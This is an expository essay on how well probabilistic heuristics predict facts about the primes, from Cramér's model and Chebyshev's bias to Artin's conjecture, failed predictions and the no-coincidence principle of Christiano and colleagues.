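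Any useful model must therefore make the chance that one number counts as prime depend on which others do. The random sieve of Banks and colleagues does this, so Pintz's theorem doesn't rule it out, but dependence alone doesn't guarantee errors of the right size.

### One wave for each zero

The explicit formula, which goes back to Riemann, shows where the regularity comes from. Let ψ(x) be the weighted count with powers of primes included, so that p², p³ and so on each count as log p too. Then, apart from terms no larger than about log x,

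ψ(x) − x = −Σ x^ρ/ρ,

where ρ runs over the zeros of the zeta function that the Riemann hypothesis concerns. By that hypothesis each zero is ½ + iγ for some real number γ. The zeros come in pairs, γ and −γ, and each pair contributes approximately

−(2√x/γ) × sin(γ·log x).

Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave in log x. The lowest zero has γ ≈ 14.13, so its wave is about 0.14√x high and repeats every time x grows by 56%. Higher zeros give smaller and faster waves. A zero with real part β above ½ would give a wave that grows like x^β and eventually outgrows the others.

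The mean square error is the square of the sum of waves, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Products of different waves average to zero, so only the squares of the individual waves remain. The nth zero has a height of about 2πn/log n, so these squares shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. Brent gives the sum as about 0.046x, provided that no zero is repeated. The typical error in ψ(x) is therefore about 0.21√x, or 2,100 when x is 100 million.

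The formula exists because the zeta function, a sum over all whole numbers, also equals a product over the primes. The sum and the product agree because every whole number factorises into primes in exactly one way. That requirement links primes of all sizes, and a set chosen by independent coin flips would not meet it.

### Primes in longer intervals

The same regularity appears within intervals. Take an interval of H numbers somewhere below N, again counting each prime as log p. Cramér's model gives the weighted count a variance of about H·log N. Montgomery and Soundararajan, in *Primes in short intervals*, conjecture that the variance is really about

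H·log(N/H)

when H lies between a small power of N and a power a little below 1. If H = N^α, this is 1 − α times Cramér's variance. An interval of one million numbers near one trillion contains about 36,200 primes. The count should typically be off by about 190 in Cramér's model, but by only about 135 according to the new formula. If H is only a power of log N, then log H is negligible beside log N and Cramér's variance is correct. For the longer intervals, Montgomery and Soundararajan call the model "actually inaccurate on average".

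For H up to nearly √N, the formula follows from a strong form of Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture. Single numbers contribute about H·log N to the variance, as in Cramér's model. Pairs of different numbers contribute nothing in the model, because the tosses are independent, but for the primes each pair contributes its singular series minus 1. The average of the singular series approaches 1 from below. The shortfall is too small to affect ordinary gaps, but over all the pairs in an interval it adds up to about H·log H. Subtracting this from H·log N gives H·log(N/H).

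For longer intervals, the evidence is more indirect. Goldston and Montgomery showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the variance formula is equivalent to a strong form of the pair correlation conjecture, which describes how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced.

An interval with more primes than expected also tends to have a neighbour with slightly fewer than expected, which would not happen with independent coin flips. *Joint distribution of primes in multiple short intervals* (2024) shows this weak negative correlation for weighted counts, if the Riemann hypothesis holds and the heights of the zeta function's zeros satisfy no linear relation with rational coefficients.

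### Twin primes

Brent's test on blocks of 10,000 numbers showed that twin primes are spread a little too evenly for independent events. It gives a much stronger result for the primes themselves. Brent reports how improbable each fit would be under independence, and the table converts those probabilities into the mean squared deviation of the block counts, as a fraction of the value expected for independent rare events. In Cramér's model the fraction would be about 0.95. The third column uses Montgomery and Soundararajan's formula with its next term, which changes log(N/H) to log(N/H) − 1.415.

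| 1,000 blocks starting at | Primes | Primes, Montgomery and Soundararajan | Twin primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 100 million | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 10 billion | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The formula fits the primes fairly well. Twin primes are much closer to 1, and Brent describes them as "more random" than the primes.

The total counts differ in the same way. Up to 10¹⁸, a count produced by independent coin flips would typically differ from the number of primes by about 155 million. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* lists a prediction based on Riemann's work that is off by only 3.5 million. But for twin primes, the error in Hardy and Littlewood's formula is about the size that chance would produce.

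Brent's explanation is that the zeros of the zeta function constrain the primes, while nothing similar seems to constrain twin primes. This is plausible, but it relies on the fact that nobody has found such a constraint on twin primes.

### Chebyshev's bias

In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev wrote in a letter that more primes seem to leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4. Up to 100,000, there are 4,808 primes with remainder 3 and 4,783 with remainder 1. The ratio of the two counts tends to 1, but this limit doesn't determine which count is larger. Granville and Martin report that remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861, loses it at the next prime, 26,863, and doesn't lead again until 616,841.

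Littlewood proved in 1914 that remainder 1 nevertheless leads infinitely often. In 1962 Knapowski and Turán conjectured that remainder 3 leads for a proportion of x that tends to 100%. According to *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021), Kaczorowski refuted this in the 1990s, assuming the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and showed that the ordinary proportion has no limit. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak instead used logarithmic density, which weights each x by 1/x. By that measure, remainder 3 leads about 99.59% of the time.

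They assumed the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions and the linear independence of the zeros' heights. Alpöge has proved the first assumption, so the figure now depends only on the second. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) explains the bias without assuming linear independence, but for weighted counts of primes.

Primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1 because of the squares of primes. Riemann's method estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes (and smaller terms for higher powers), and this total splits about evenly between the two remainders. Every odd square leaves remainder 1, so the primes with remainder 1 should fall short by about half the number of primes up to √x. For x = 100,000, the predicted lead for remainder 3 is about 32, and the actual lead is 25. The waves from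 the zeros of the relevant L-function are similar in size to the predicted lead, so they occasionally reverse it.

We can see the bias only because the primes are more regular than coin tosses. If coin tosses had decided which odd numbers were prime, the two counts up to 100,000 would typically differ by about 88 in either direction, and the bias would be hard to see. It would be even harder to see for larger x, because the noise would grow faster than the bias.

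Squares also explain why Li(x) usually exceeds the number of primes up to x. Li(x) is larger at every power of ten from 10⁸ to 10²² in Granville and Martin's table, but Littlewood proved that this inequality, too, reverses infinitely often. Granville and Martin expect the first reversal near x = 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

The explanation for Chebyshev's bias comes from the explicit formula. Hardy and Littlewood's conjectures don't imply the bias, because even their strong form allows errors slightly larger than √x, while the bias is only about √x/log x.

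### The last digits of consecutive primes

A much larger bias appears when we look at consecutive primes. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending is about equally common. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, counted the last digits of each prime and the next one for the first hundred million primes. If all 16 combinations were equally likely, each would occur about 6.25 million times, give or take a few thousand. The actual counts, in millions, are:

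| Last digit of the prime | Next prime ends in 1 | Ends in 3 | Ends in 7 | Ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

A prime is much less likely than expected to have the same last digit as the previous prime. Chebyshev's bias can't explain this, since it favours the digits 3 and 7, and those digits repeat least often.

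A prime ending in 1 is followed by another prime ending in 1 less than 25% of the time, partly because numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 each have a chance to be prime first. If each candidate near two billion were prime independently with the same probability, the last digit 1 would repeat about 20.6% of the time. The actual figure is 18.5%. The singular series also affects how often particular pairs of last digits occur. A later version of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) points out that the most common gap in this range is 6, which takes a last digit of 1 to 7.

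But this simple effect shrinks like 1/log x, and Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan predict a bias that shrinks more slowly. To derive it, they count the n for which n and n + h are prime and no number in between is. They express this last condition using inclusion–exclusion and apply Hardy and Littlewood's formula to each term. They keep only the terms in which the singular series involves at most two numbers, because Montgomery and Soundararajan's work suggests that the larger sets nearly cancel. Finally, they add the results over every h that gives the required last digits.

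The bias comes from the shortfall in the singular series that also makes long intervals more regular. Once we allow separately for divisibility by 2 and 5, the part of the shortfall that keeps growing falls entirely on differences divisible by 10, which are the ones that repeat the last digit. The predicted number of repeats for each digit is approximately

(π(x)/16) × (1 − 1.5 × log log x/log x − 0.34/log x).

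For the first hundred million primes this gives 4.8 million, somewhat above the actual 4.4 to 4.6 million. The unsimplified formula fits better. It gives 8.63 billion pairs of consecutive primes up to 10¹² that both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The actual number is 8.60 billion, and an equal share would be 9.40 billion. The bias disappears in the limit, but so slowly that even among primes with 100 digits, repeated last digits should be nearly 4% rarer than an equal share.

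Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan also conjecture that, when primes are divided by 3 or 4, pairs of consecutive primes with different remainders outnumber pairs with the same remainder up to every x from 5 onwards. Chebyshev's bias, by contrast, reverses infinitely often.

Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture therefore already implied the bias, if we accept both a version that holds uniformly for many patterns and the step that discards larger sets. Even so, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan write that any model based on randomness would strongly suggest equal frequencies. Knapowski and Turán had guessed that the combinations were not equally probable, and Ko had published numerical evidence of the bias. Ash, Beltis, Gross and Sinnott had derived a prediction from Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture, but it was a large sum of singular series from which they couldn't tell whether the frequencies would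 become equal in the limit.

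## How often have these heuristics been right?

Nobody has kept a complete list of heuristic predictions about the primes, so their success rate is unknown. Many predictions agree with counts of primes, but that doesn't prove them right, since no count up to 10¹⁸ could have revealed the irregularities in Maier's theorem. The best evidence comes from predictions that someone has proved or disproved.

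### Predictions that became theorems

Most of the confirmed predictions are about patterns with more than one free variable. One example is four primes in equal steps, such as 5, 11, 17 and 23. There are about N²/6 ways to choose a starting number a and a step d with a + 3d at most N. If the four numbers were prime independently, about N²/(6 log⁴N) of these progressions would consist of primes. Hardy and Littlewood's correction multiplies this estimate by a factor for each prime. The factor for 2 is 4, because all four numbers are odd when a is odd and d is even, which has probability 1/4 rather than the 1/16 that independence would give. The factor for 3 is 9/8, and the product over all primes is about 2.86.

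In work completed in 2012, Ben Green, Terence Tao and Tamar Ziegler proved that this formula is right in the limit for every pattern of linear expressions in which none determines another. This condition excludes twin primes, where n determines n + 2, and Goldbach's problem, where the total and one prime determine the other. But in the late 1930s several mathematicians proved that Hardy and Littlewood's Goldbach formula is accurate for all but a vanishing proportion of even numbers.

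The Bateman–Horn conjecture, which extends the tuples conjecture to polynomials, has also passed some tests. *The Bateman–Horn conjecture* (Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia, 2020) points out that it implies the prime number theorem and the Green–Tao theorem, which states that the primes contain equally spaced sequences of every length. If either theorem had been false, the conjecture would have been false too. But nobody has proved that any single polynomial of degree 2 or more takes infinitely many prime values. *AI and Number Theory* (Shi, 2026), which records the open problems from a workshop held that May, lists primes of the form n² + 1 among those that seemed out of reach.

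There is only a partial result for twin primes. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by at most 70 million. James Maynard reduced this to 600, and the open collaboration Polymath reduced it to 246. That record stood until August 2026, when Julia Stadlmann reached 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026). Within days Axiom Math, Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to reach 212, 188 and 186, according to an interview for China Science Daily by Han (韩, 2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) cites four preprints with similar improvements.

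Since Maynard, these proofs have started from an admissible pattern and shown that, infinitely often, at least two of its members are prime together. The bound of 246 uses a pattern with 50 members, and an admissible pattern of width 186 can have 40. The tuples conjecture predicts that all 40 are prime together infinitely often, so the theorem confirms a small part of the conjecture and doesn't test the predicted frequency. Weijie Su, who obtained the 186 with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, told Han that the twin prime conjecture is still far off. With an extra unproved assumption, the method reaches 6. The parity barrier prevents it from going lower, because sieves cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. The twin prime and Goldbach conjectures remain open.

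Mathematicians have overcome the barrier in a close relative of the whole numbers. Polynomials with coefficients in a finite number system of q elements also factorise uniquely, and the irreducible ones take the place of primes. About one in n of the polynomials of degree n is irreducible, much as about one in log x of the numbers near x is prime. In 2022 Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman published a proof of the twin prime formula in this setting, for every q that is a power of an odd prime p and larger than 685,090 × p². They could use information that sieves lack, because a polynomial's discriminant, which can be computed without factorising the polynomial, shows whether the number of prime factors is odd or even. Their result seems a more serious test than the bounded gaps, because it checks the constant in the formula as well as the existence of twins.

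### Artin's overlooked dependence

The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every 6 digits, the longest period possible for a denominator of 7. For a prime p other than 2 and 5, 1/p has the full period of p − 1 digits exactly when 10 is a primitive root modulo p, meaning that the powers of 10 leave every nonzero remainder when divided by p. In 1927 Emil Artin predicted how often 10 and other whole numbers are primitive roots modulo a prime.

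A number a that p doesn't divide fails to be a primitive root modulo p if, for some prime q, q divides p − 1 and a leaves the same remainder as a qth power. The first condition holds for one prime p in every q − 1, and the second then has a chance of 1/q. If failures at different q are independent, the proportion of primes that avoid them all is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/20) × … ≈ 0.374.

In 1957 Derrick and Emma Lehmer compared this with computer counts and found that it didn't fit for some values of a, including a = 5. By quadratic reciprocity, which Gauss had proved by 1801, 5 leaves the same remainder as a square on division by p whenever 5 divides p − 1. Every prime that fails at q = 5 therefore also fails at q = 2, so the factor 1 − 1/20 should be removed, which raises the proportion to 0.394.

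Among the 9,592 primes up to 100,000, the correction raises the expected number from about 3,587 to 3,776, a difference of four standard deviations. Among the primes up to 10,000 it adds only 24, which could easily be lost in random variation. When Artin was told of the discrepancy, he accepted the correction and admitted he had been careless. He was a leading expert on reciprocity laws, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the mistake. The dependence between the conditions at 2 and 5 was obvious only to someone who thought to compare them.

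Christopher Hooley proved the corrected density in 1967, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions (Johnston and Naik 2026, *The least prime with a given primitive root*). These functions belong to larger number systems, and Alpöge's proof of November 2026 covers only the ordinary zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups and small generators* (Frei, Sofos and Widmer 2026) describes a weaker theorem from October 2026, that no Dedekind zeta function has a zero with real part above 1 − 1/6000, but Hooley's argument requires much more than that.

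The tuples conjecture also supports Artin's prediction. Soundararajan notes that if a prime p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 40 and 2p + 1 is also prime, then 10 is a primitive root modulo 2p + 1. For example, 83 and 167 are both prime, and 1/167 has a period of 166 digits. If there are infinitely many such pairs, as Hardy and Littlewood's reasoning predicts, then 10 is a primitive root for infinitely many primes.

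### Cubes and fourth powers

Assuming independence also gives predictions about whether an equation has solutions, but the prediction is wrong for a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. There are about N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N, and a³ + b³ − c³ is a number of size about N³. If it equals zero about as often as it equals any other number of that size, each doubling of N adds about the same expected number of solutions. A more careful calculation gives one solution for every five doublings, or about four with c up to one million. The heuristic therefore predicts infinitely many solutions overall, but Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none.

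The heuristic fails because solutions are connected. If a³ + b³ = k·c³ for some fixed k, then

[a(a³ + 2b³)]³ − [b(2a³ + b³)]³ = k·[c(a³ − b³)]³.

One solution therefore usually leads to another with about four times as many digits, if we allow negative numbers. For k = 9, the solution 2³ + 1³ = 9 × 1³ gives 20³ − 17³ = 9 × 7³, and the next step gives 188,479³ − 36,520³ = 9 × 90,391³. For k = 1, Euler argued that any solution would lead to a smaller one, and so on without end, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. The heuristic treats every larger range as a new chance of finding a solution, even though a large solution can exist only if a small one does.

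Euler also conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. Here there are N⁴ choices and values of size about N⁴, so the heuristic again expects infinitely many solutions, though only about one for every 14 doublings. By 1967, searches had covered every d up to 220,000 without finding one. The crude estimate for that range is only about 1.2 solutions, so finding none had a chance of nearly 30% and was weak evidence for Euler. In 1988 Noam Elkies published

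2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴,

and Roger Frye then found the smallest solution, with d = 422,481. Elkies's solutions are connected too, but in this case the connection produces infinitely many more of them.

The calculation for cubes is almost the same as the one for fourth powers, yet it gives the wrong answer for one equation and the right answer for the other, and the count of choices doesn't distinguish them. The prediction is less delicate when the expected number of solutions is finite and small, as it is for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, and Fermat's Last Theorem agrees with it in that case.

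### A parity conspiracy that exists

The polynomials that confirmed the twin prime formula also supply the clearest failure of the Bateman–Horn conjecture. Take polynomials in u with coefficients 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, and consider the values of

g(u)⁸ + u³

as g runs over all such polynomials. For g = 0 the value is u³, and for g = 1 it is u³ + 1. These share no factor, so no single prime divides every value. The expression T⁸ + u³ doesn't factorise either. The analogue of the Bateman–Horn conjecture therefore predicts infinitely many prime values.

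Richard Swan proved in 1962 that there are none. With g = u + 1, for example, the value is

u⁸ + u³ + 1 = (u³ + u + 1)(u⁵ + u³ + u² + u + 1).

Every value has either a repeated factor or an even number of prime factors, so none of them is prime. A correlation of this kind would make the twin prime formula wrong without changing the singular series.

Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross explained in 2008 that this can happen when T appears only in powers that are multiples of p, where p is the number of ones that add up to zero (2 in the example). The discriminant can then make an even number of prime factors more common than an odd number, or the reverse, and the predicted count of prime values can be wrong by a fixed percentage. Their corrected formula includes an extra factor that measures this imbalance, and it fits the actual counts. No polynomial over the whole numbers has this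 special form, so the example doesn't refute the original conjecture. But it shows that checking divisibility by each prime separately isn't always enough, and before Swan's proof a number theorist might well have presumed that it was.

Predictions have also failed in counting number fields, the systems we get by adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions. Gunter Malle predicted how many number fields have a given symmetry group and a discriminant up to X. In 2005 Jürgen Klüners found a group of order 18 for which the prediction is a constant times √X, while the true number is at least a constant times √X·log X. Some of the fields contain the complex cube roots of 1, which allows more extensions than Malle's formula accounts for. This example is looser because Malle argued mainly from group theory and known cases.

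### When the counts pointed the wrong way

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every x from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. If coin tosses decided between odd and even, each would be in the majority infinitely often, and the conjecture would be false. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it is false, before anyone knew a counterexample. The smallest is x = 906,150,257.

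Let μ(n) be 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number, and 0 if some prime factor repeats. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that the sum of μ(n) up to x is smaller than √x in size for every x above 1. If the nonzero values were independent coin tosses, the sum would exceed √x in size again and again, so the coin-toss model predicts that the Mertens conjecture is false. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is, though computers have since checked it up to 10¹⁶ without finding an exception. The model also predicts that the sum stays below x^(½+ε) in size for any positive ε and all large enough x. This is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved, so we don't yet know whether the model is right about it.

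The coin-toss model arguably deserves only partial credit for these predictions, because it fits the data poorly. Random signs would give a typical sum of about 0.78√x, but the sum in Mertens's conjecture never reaches 0.58√x between 201 and 10¹⁶. In a series of fair coin tosses, one side would keep the lead as long as it does in Pólya's problem only about once in 38,000 attempts. The data were therefore good evidence that the signs are not independent coin tosses. The model still correctly predicted that both conjectures fail, because one large enough fluctuation refutes either of them. Odlyzko and te Riele's disproof of Mertens's conjecture relies on the zeros of the zeta function, which contribute waves to the sum that sometimes line up, and not on any randomness in the signs.

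### How many open problems have a heuristic argument?

To see how widely the presumption of independence applies, Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category "Unsolved problems in number theory". They estimated that they could find a convincing probabilistic heuristic for more than 75% of the conjectures. Cramér's model justifies about 30%, and calculations like the ones for cubes and fourth powers justify about 6%. Most of the remaining problems involve advanced concepts or arguments that are hard to judge without expertise, and they thought an expert could probably raise the figure above 90%.

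They warn readers not to take these estimates too seriously. Without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they had no good way to reduce their own bias or measure how often someone could make an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion.

The second problem matters more. The tally measures how often people could find a heuristic argument. It couldn't measure how often those arguments are right, because the answers to all 105 problems were unknown. If convincing heuristics were as easy to find for false statements as for true ones, the 75% figure would be no reason to trust them.

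### Which predictions enter the record

People rarely publish a heuristic that disagrees with a small table of computed values. The argument that infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers are both prime is now only a teaching example, and number theorists must have discarded many less silly arguments in private. This makes the published record look better than the method. Surprising failures, like the one Maier found, have the opposite effect because they attract more attention than another correct count.

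The successes also overlap. Counts of twin primes, of primes that differ by 4, and of longer patterns all test the same formula, so their good fits are not independent successes.

It also matters whether a correction came from the data or from theory.

| Prediction | What exposed the error | Could counts have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sylvester's Goldbach constant, 1871 | Hardy and Littlewood's argument about totals, 1922 | Yes, but small tables favoured the wrong constant |
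| Artin's density for a = 5, 1927 | The Lehmers' counts, 1957 | Yes, with several thousand primes |
| Cramér's model for short intervals, 1936 | Maier's proof, 1985 | Not in practice |
| Equally common pairs of last digits | Counts, before Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan's formula of 2016 | Yes, easily |

Although Artin's correction came after the data, it is more convincing than a mere fit, because quadratic reciprocity determines the new factor exactly, along with the factors for other values of a. For a = 13 the factor is 156/155, and for a = 10 there is no correction. But the table shows that number theorists haven't reliably found the missing correlations on their own. Without computers, Artin's mistake might have lasted much longer.

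A fairer test would use problems whose answers were unknown when someone wrote down the heuristic. The wave of AI proofs in 2026 offers many candidates. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, 78 of them counterexamples. No refutation from the 2026 wave is known to have overturned a prediction about the primes of the kind Hardy and Littlewood made. One of OpenAI's proofs ruled out exceptional zeros, which removed one threat to the predictions about large gaps.

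Nobody seems to have checked how many of the statements refuted by the 78 counterexamples had a good heuristic argument behind them. Such a check would need a baseline, since always guessing that there was no counterexample would have been right for 79% of the 372 problems. Those problems also aren't a random sample. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000, and the ones it solved may well have more structure to exploit.

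## When a heuristic prediction fails, is there always a reason?

Suppose the twin primes stopped at 10¹⁸. Hardy and Littlewood's formula predicts about 750 trillion more pairs before 2 × 10¹⁸, but a search finds none. Christiano and colleagues pose a similar thought experiment. At some point we should obviously stop betting on the formula, because the counts outweigh the argument behind it. It is less obvious whether the twin primes could have stopped for no reason, or whether there must be an argument that everyone had overlooked, such as a hidden link between the numbers of prime factors of n and n+2.

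Gowers thinks mathematicians assume that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason, an assumption he calls the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, instead of about 10%, the excess would be more than 30 standard deviations. Someone reasoning from observed cases would expect the excess to continue, but someone who accepts the principle would expect an explanation, which might or might not imply that the excess continues.

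### Soundness

To make the principle precise, Christiano and colleagues imagine a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability. One person presents arguments against the statement, and another then replies. The statement is heuristically plausible if there is some positive probability that the replies can always restore, whatever the first person presents. In symbols, φ is plausible if

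inf_A sup_B P(φ, given A and B) > 0,

where A is any set of arguments and B is any set added afterwards. An estimator is sound if every true statement is plausible.

A sound estimator must keep the probability of every true statement above zero, which is a strong requirement for statements about all whole numbers. If a property has a 99.9% chance of holding for each number, independently, then it holds for the first 10,000 numbers with probability about 0.00005, and for all numbers with probability 0. So whenever a checkable property does hold for every number, a sound estimator needs an argument that the chance of an exception shrinks quickly as the numbers grow. If the twin primes stopped at 10¹⁸, there would have to be an argument that made this plausible.

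An estimator can also be sound for uninteresting reasons. It could never assign probability 0 without a disproof, or always follow the longest argument, so that whoever argues second wins. It could count a long list of confirmed cases as an argument, which would make almost any true general statement plausible. Or it could always reserve some probability for undiscovered reasons. Christiano and colleagues therefore care about soundness only for estimators that work from the structure of a problem and don't generalise from observed cases.

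Some true statements should get a very low probability. Chaitin's number Omega is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts, and no computable method can guess its first k binary digits better than chance. There are 2ᵏ possible guesses, so the right one should get a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ. But stating that guess takes about k bits. There are at most 2ᵏ sentences shorter than k bits, so if a well-calibrated estimator gives some of them probabilities below 2⁻ᵏ, we should expect at most about one of those to be true. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose that a true sentence of length k should keep a probability above ε × 2⁻ᵏ, for some small fixed ε.

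This rule separates ordinary luck from outrageous coincidence. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a 1% event that takes 10 bits to specify. There are 1,024 specifications of that length, so if each describes a 1% event, about ten of the events should happen by chance and need no explanation. "There are no twin primes above 10¹⁸" is a short sentence with a heuristic probability of 0, so if it were true, it would need an explanation.

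### Do regularities get explained?

Nobody has an estimator to test for soundness, but Christiano and colleagues make a related prediction that whenever mathematicians notice a numerical regularity, they should eventually find a heuristic argument for it, even if they can't find a proof. Christiano and colleagues believe this has already happened for a significant majority of well-studied regularities, and that a thorough investigation of an unexplained one would very likely succeed within months or years.

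The number-theoretic record fits this prediction, but much of it is a poor test. Maier discovered the irregularities in short intervals by proving that they exist, and the proof also explained them. A fairer test is a regularity that someone noticed in data before anyone could explain it. Three examples are Chebyshev's bias, the discrepancy in Artin's density for a = 5, and the tendency of consecutive primes to have different last digits. All three now have explanations, though Chebyshev's bias went unexplained for many decades.

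These cases could be a biased sample, because people write more about puzzles that someone has solved. Christiano and colleagues reply that mathematicians would be unlikely to forget a regularity nobody could explain, because it would be so interesting. That is convincing for famous puzzles, but less so for an odd pattern that someone saw in a table and never pursued. The verdict also depends on which arguments people find convincing, as it does in their survey of open problems.

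### True without a proof

Some mathematicians think that simple statements can be true for no deep reason. Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, gives an example based on this rule: if n is even, replace it by 3n/2; if n is odd, replace it by the whole number nearest to 3n/4. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Every number has exactly one predecessor under the rule, so the sequence either returns to 8 or never repeats. Conway believes that it never returns, and that nobody can prove this.

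If large numbers in the sequence are equally likely to be even or odd, each step multiplies them by 1.5 or 0.75 with equal probability, and they double about every 12 steps. After 200,000 steps the sequence has passed 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. The average of 1/1.5 and 1/0.75 is 1, so the chance of ever falling by a factor of F is at most 1/F, and the chance of getting back to 8 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁹⁹⁹. Conway calls such statements "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious. He expects no proof because a proof would have to rule out a return completely, and the sequence avoids 8 only because a return is so unlikely.

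Conway wrote that one of his sequences casts some doubt on the probabilistic argument. The sequence that starts at 82 falls by a factor of about 76,000 over 227 steps in which it should have grown by a factor of several hundred thousand. But he had charted six sequences for 20,000 steps in each direction, and coin-toss sequences of that total length would contain a fall this large roughly 10% of the time, so the doubt seems slight.

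The physicist Freeman Dyson gave a similar example in 2005, in reply to a question from the website Edge. He claimed that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. This is easy to check for powers of 2 below a billion. If the digits of larger powers are random, the chance that any of them gives a match is less than one in a billion. Dyson concluded that the statement is true only because a counterexample is so unlikely, and that it cannot be proved, because a proof would need some non-random property of the digits.

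Powers of 3 have such a property. Reversing a number doesn't change the sum of its digits, so the reverse of a multiple of 3 is also a multiple of 3. No power of 2 is a multiple of 3, so none can be the reverse of a power of 3.

The digits of powers of 5 aren't entirely random either. *A Challenge From Dyson* (2014) points out that only eight of the 100,000 possible five-digit endings occur among the larger powers of 5. The first five digits of nearly every large power of 2 therefore rule out its reversal being a power of 5. A commenter there notes that 2 × 5 = 10, the base we write the digits in, so powers of 2 and powers of 5 might be connected in a way that Dyson overlooked. *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable* (Calude, 2018) lists as open questions whether the conjecture is true, whether it is unprovable from the standard axioms of set theory, and what probability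 Dyson had in mind. Dyson's claim that no proof exists is itself defeasible, because it depends on the assumption that the digits have no further structure.

Even if Conway and Dyson are right, their examples don't contradict soundness. Both statements lack a proof but have a good heuristic argument, so a reasonable estimator would give them probabilities close to 1. A counterexample to soundness would have to be a true statement that is heuristically unlikely, with no further argument that makes it less surprising. Christiano and colleagues agree with Conway that unprovable truths are probably common, and suggest that proofs succeed so often because mathematicians choose subjects with enough structure for proofs to be possible.

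The best candidate Christiano and colleagues know of for a prediction that fails without a reason concerns the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If each of the infinitely many possible proofs from these axioms had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would, yet mathematicians believe that none does. By Gödel's theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that it is.

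There may still be a heuristic argument that the axioms are consistent. The axioms describe sets built up in stages from smaller ones. If the stages continue up to an inaccessible cardinal, a size too large to reach from below by the usual operations, they produce a collection of sets that satisfies every axiom, which would prove consistency. But Christiano and colleagues say they have no idea whether it is heuristically plausible that such a cardinal exists. They think it is too early to judge the case without a working estimator. That seems right, but it leaves the principle with an unresolved exception.

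### A version for circuits

For statements about finite objects, soundness is trivial, because a long enough argument can check every case. But suppose a circuit with 100 input bits always outputs 1. Checking all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would prove this without making it less surprising, since each check would seem to succeed by luck. A real explanation should be much shorter than the list of cases.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

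There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of them has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We should therefore expect about 2ⁿ such cases. The chance that there are none, which is property P, is about e^(−2ⁿ), or roughly e^(−1,000,000) for n = 20. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, which for n = 20 allows at most about e^160,000 circuits, so we should not expect even one of them to have property P by chance. Yet some circuits do have it, such as the one that flips every bit, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

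The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise the structure responsible. The checker receives a circuit and a string of advice, and must satisfy two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of reasonable length (at most polynomial in the size of the circuit) makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The checker doesn't have to establish that the circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. On average, we should expect only one setting of those 2n bits to end in n zeros both before and after scrambling, so the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind will therefore have property P with no further structure to explain it. The checker has to accept them based on the unchanged bits alone, even though most circuits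 of this kind lack the property.

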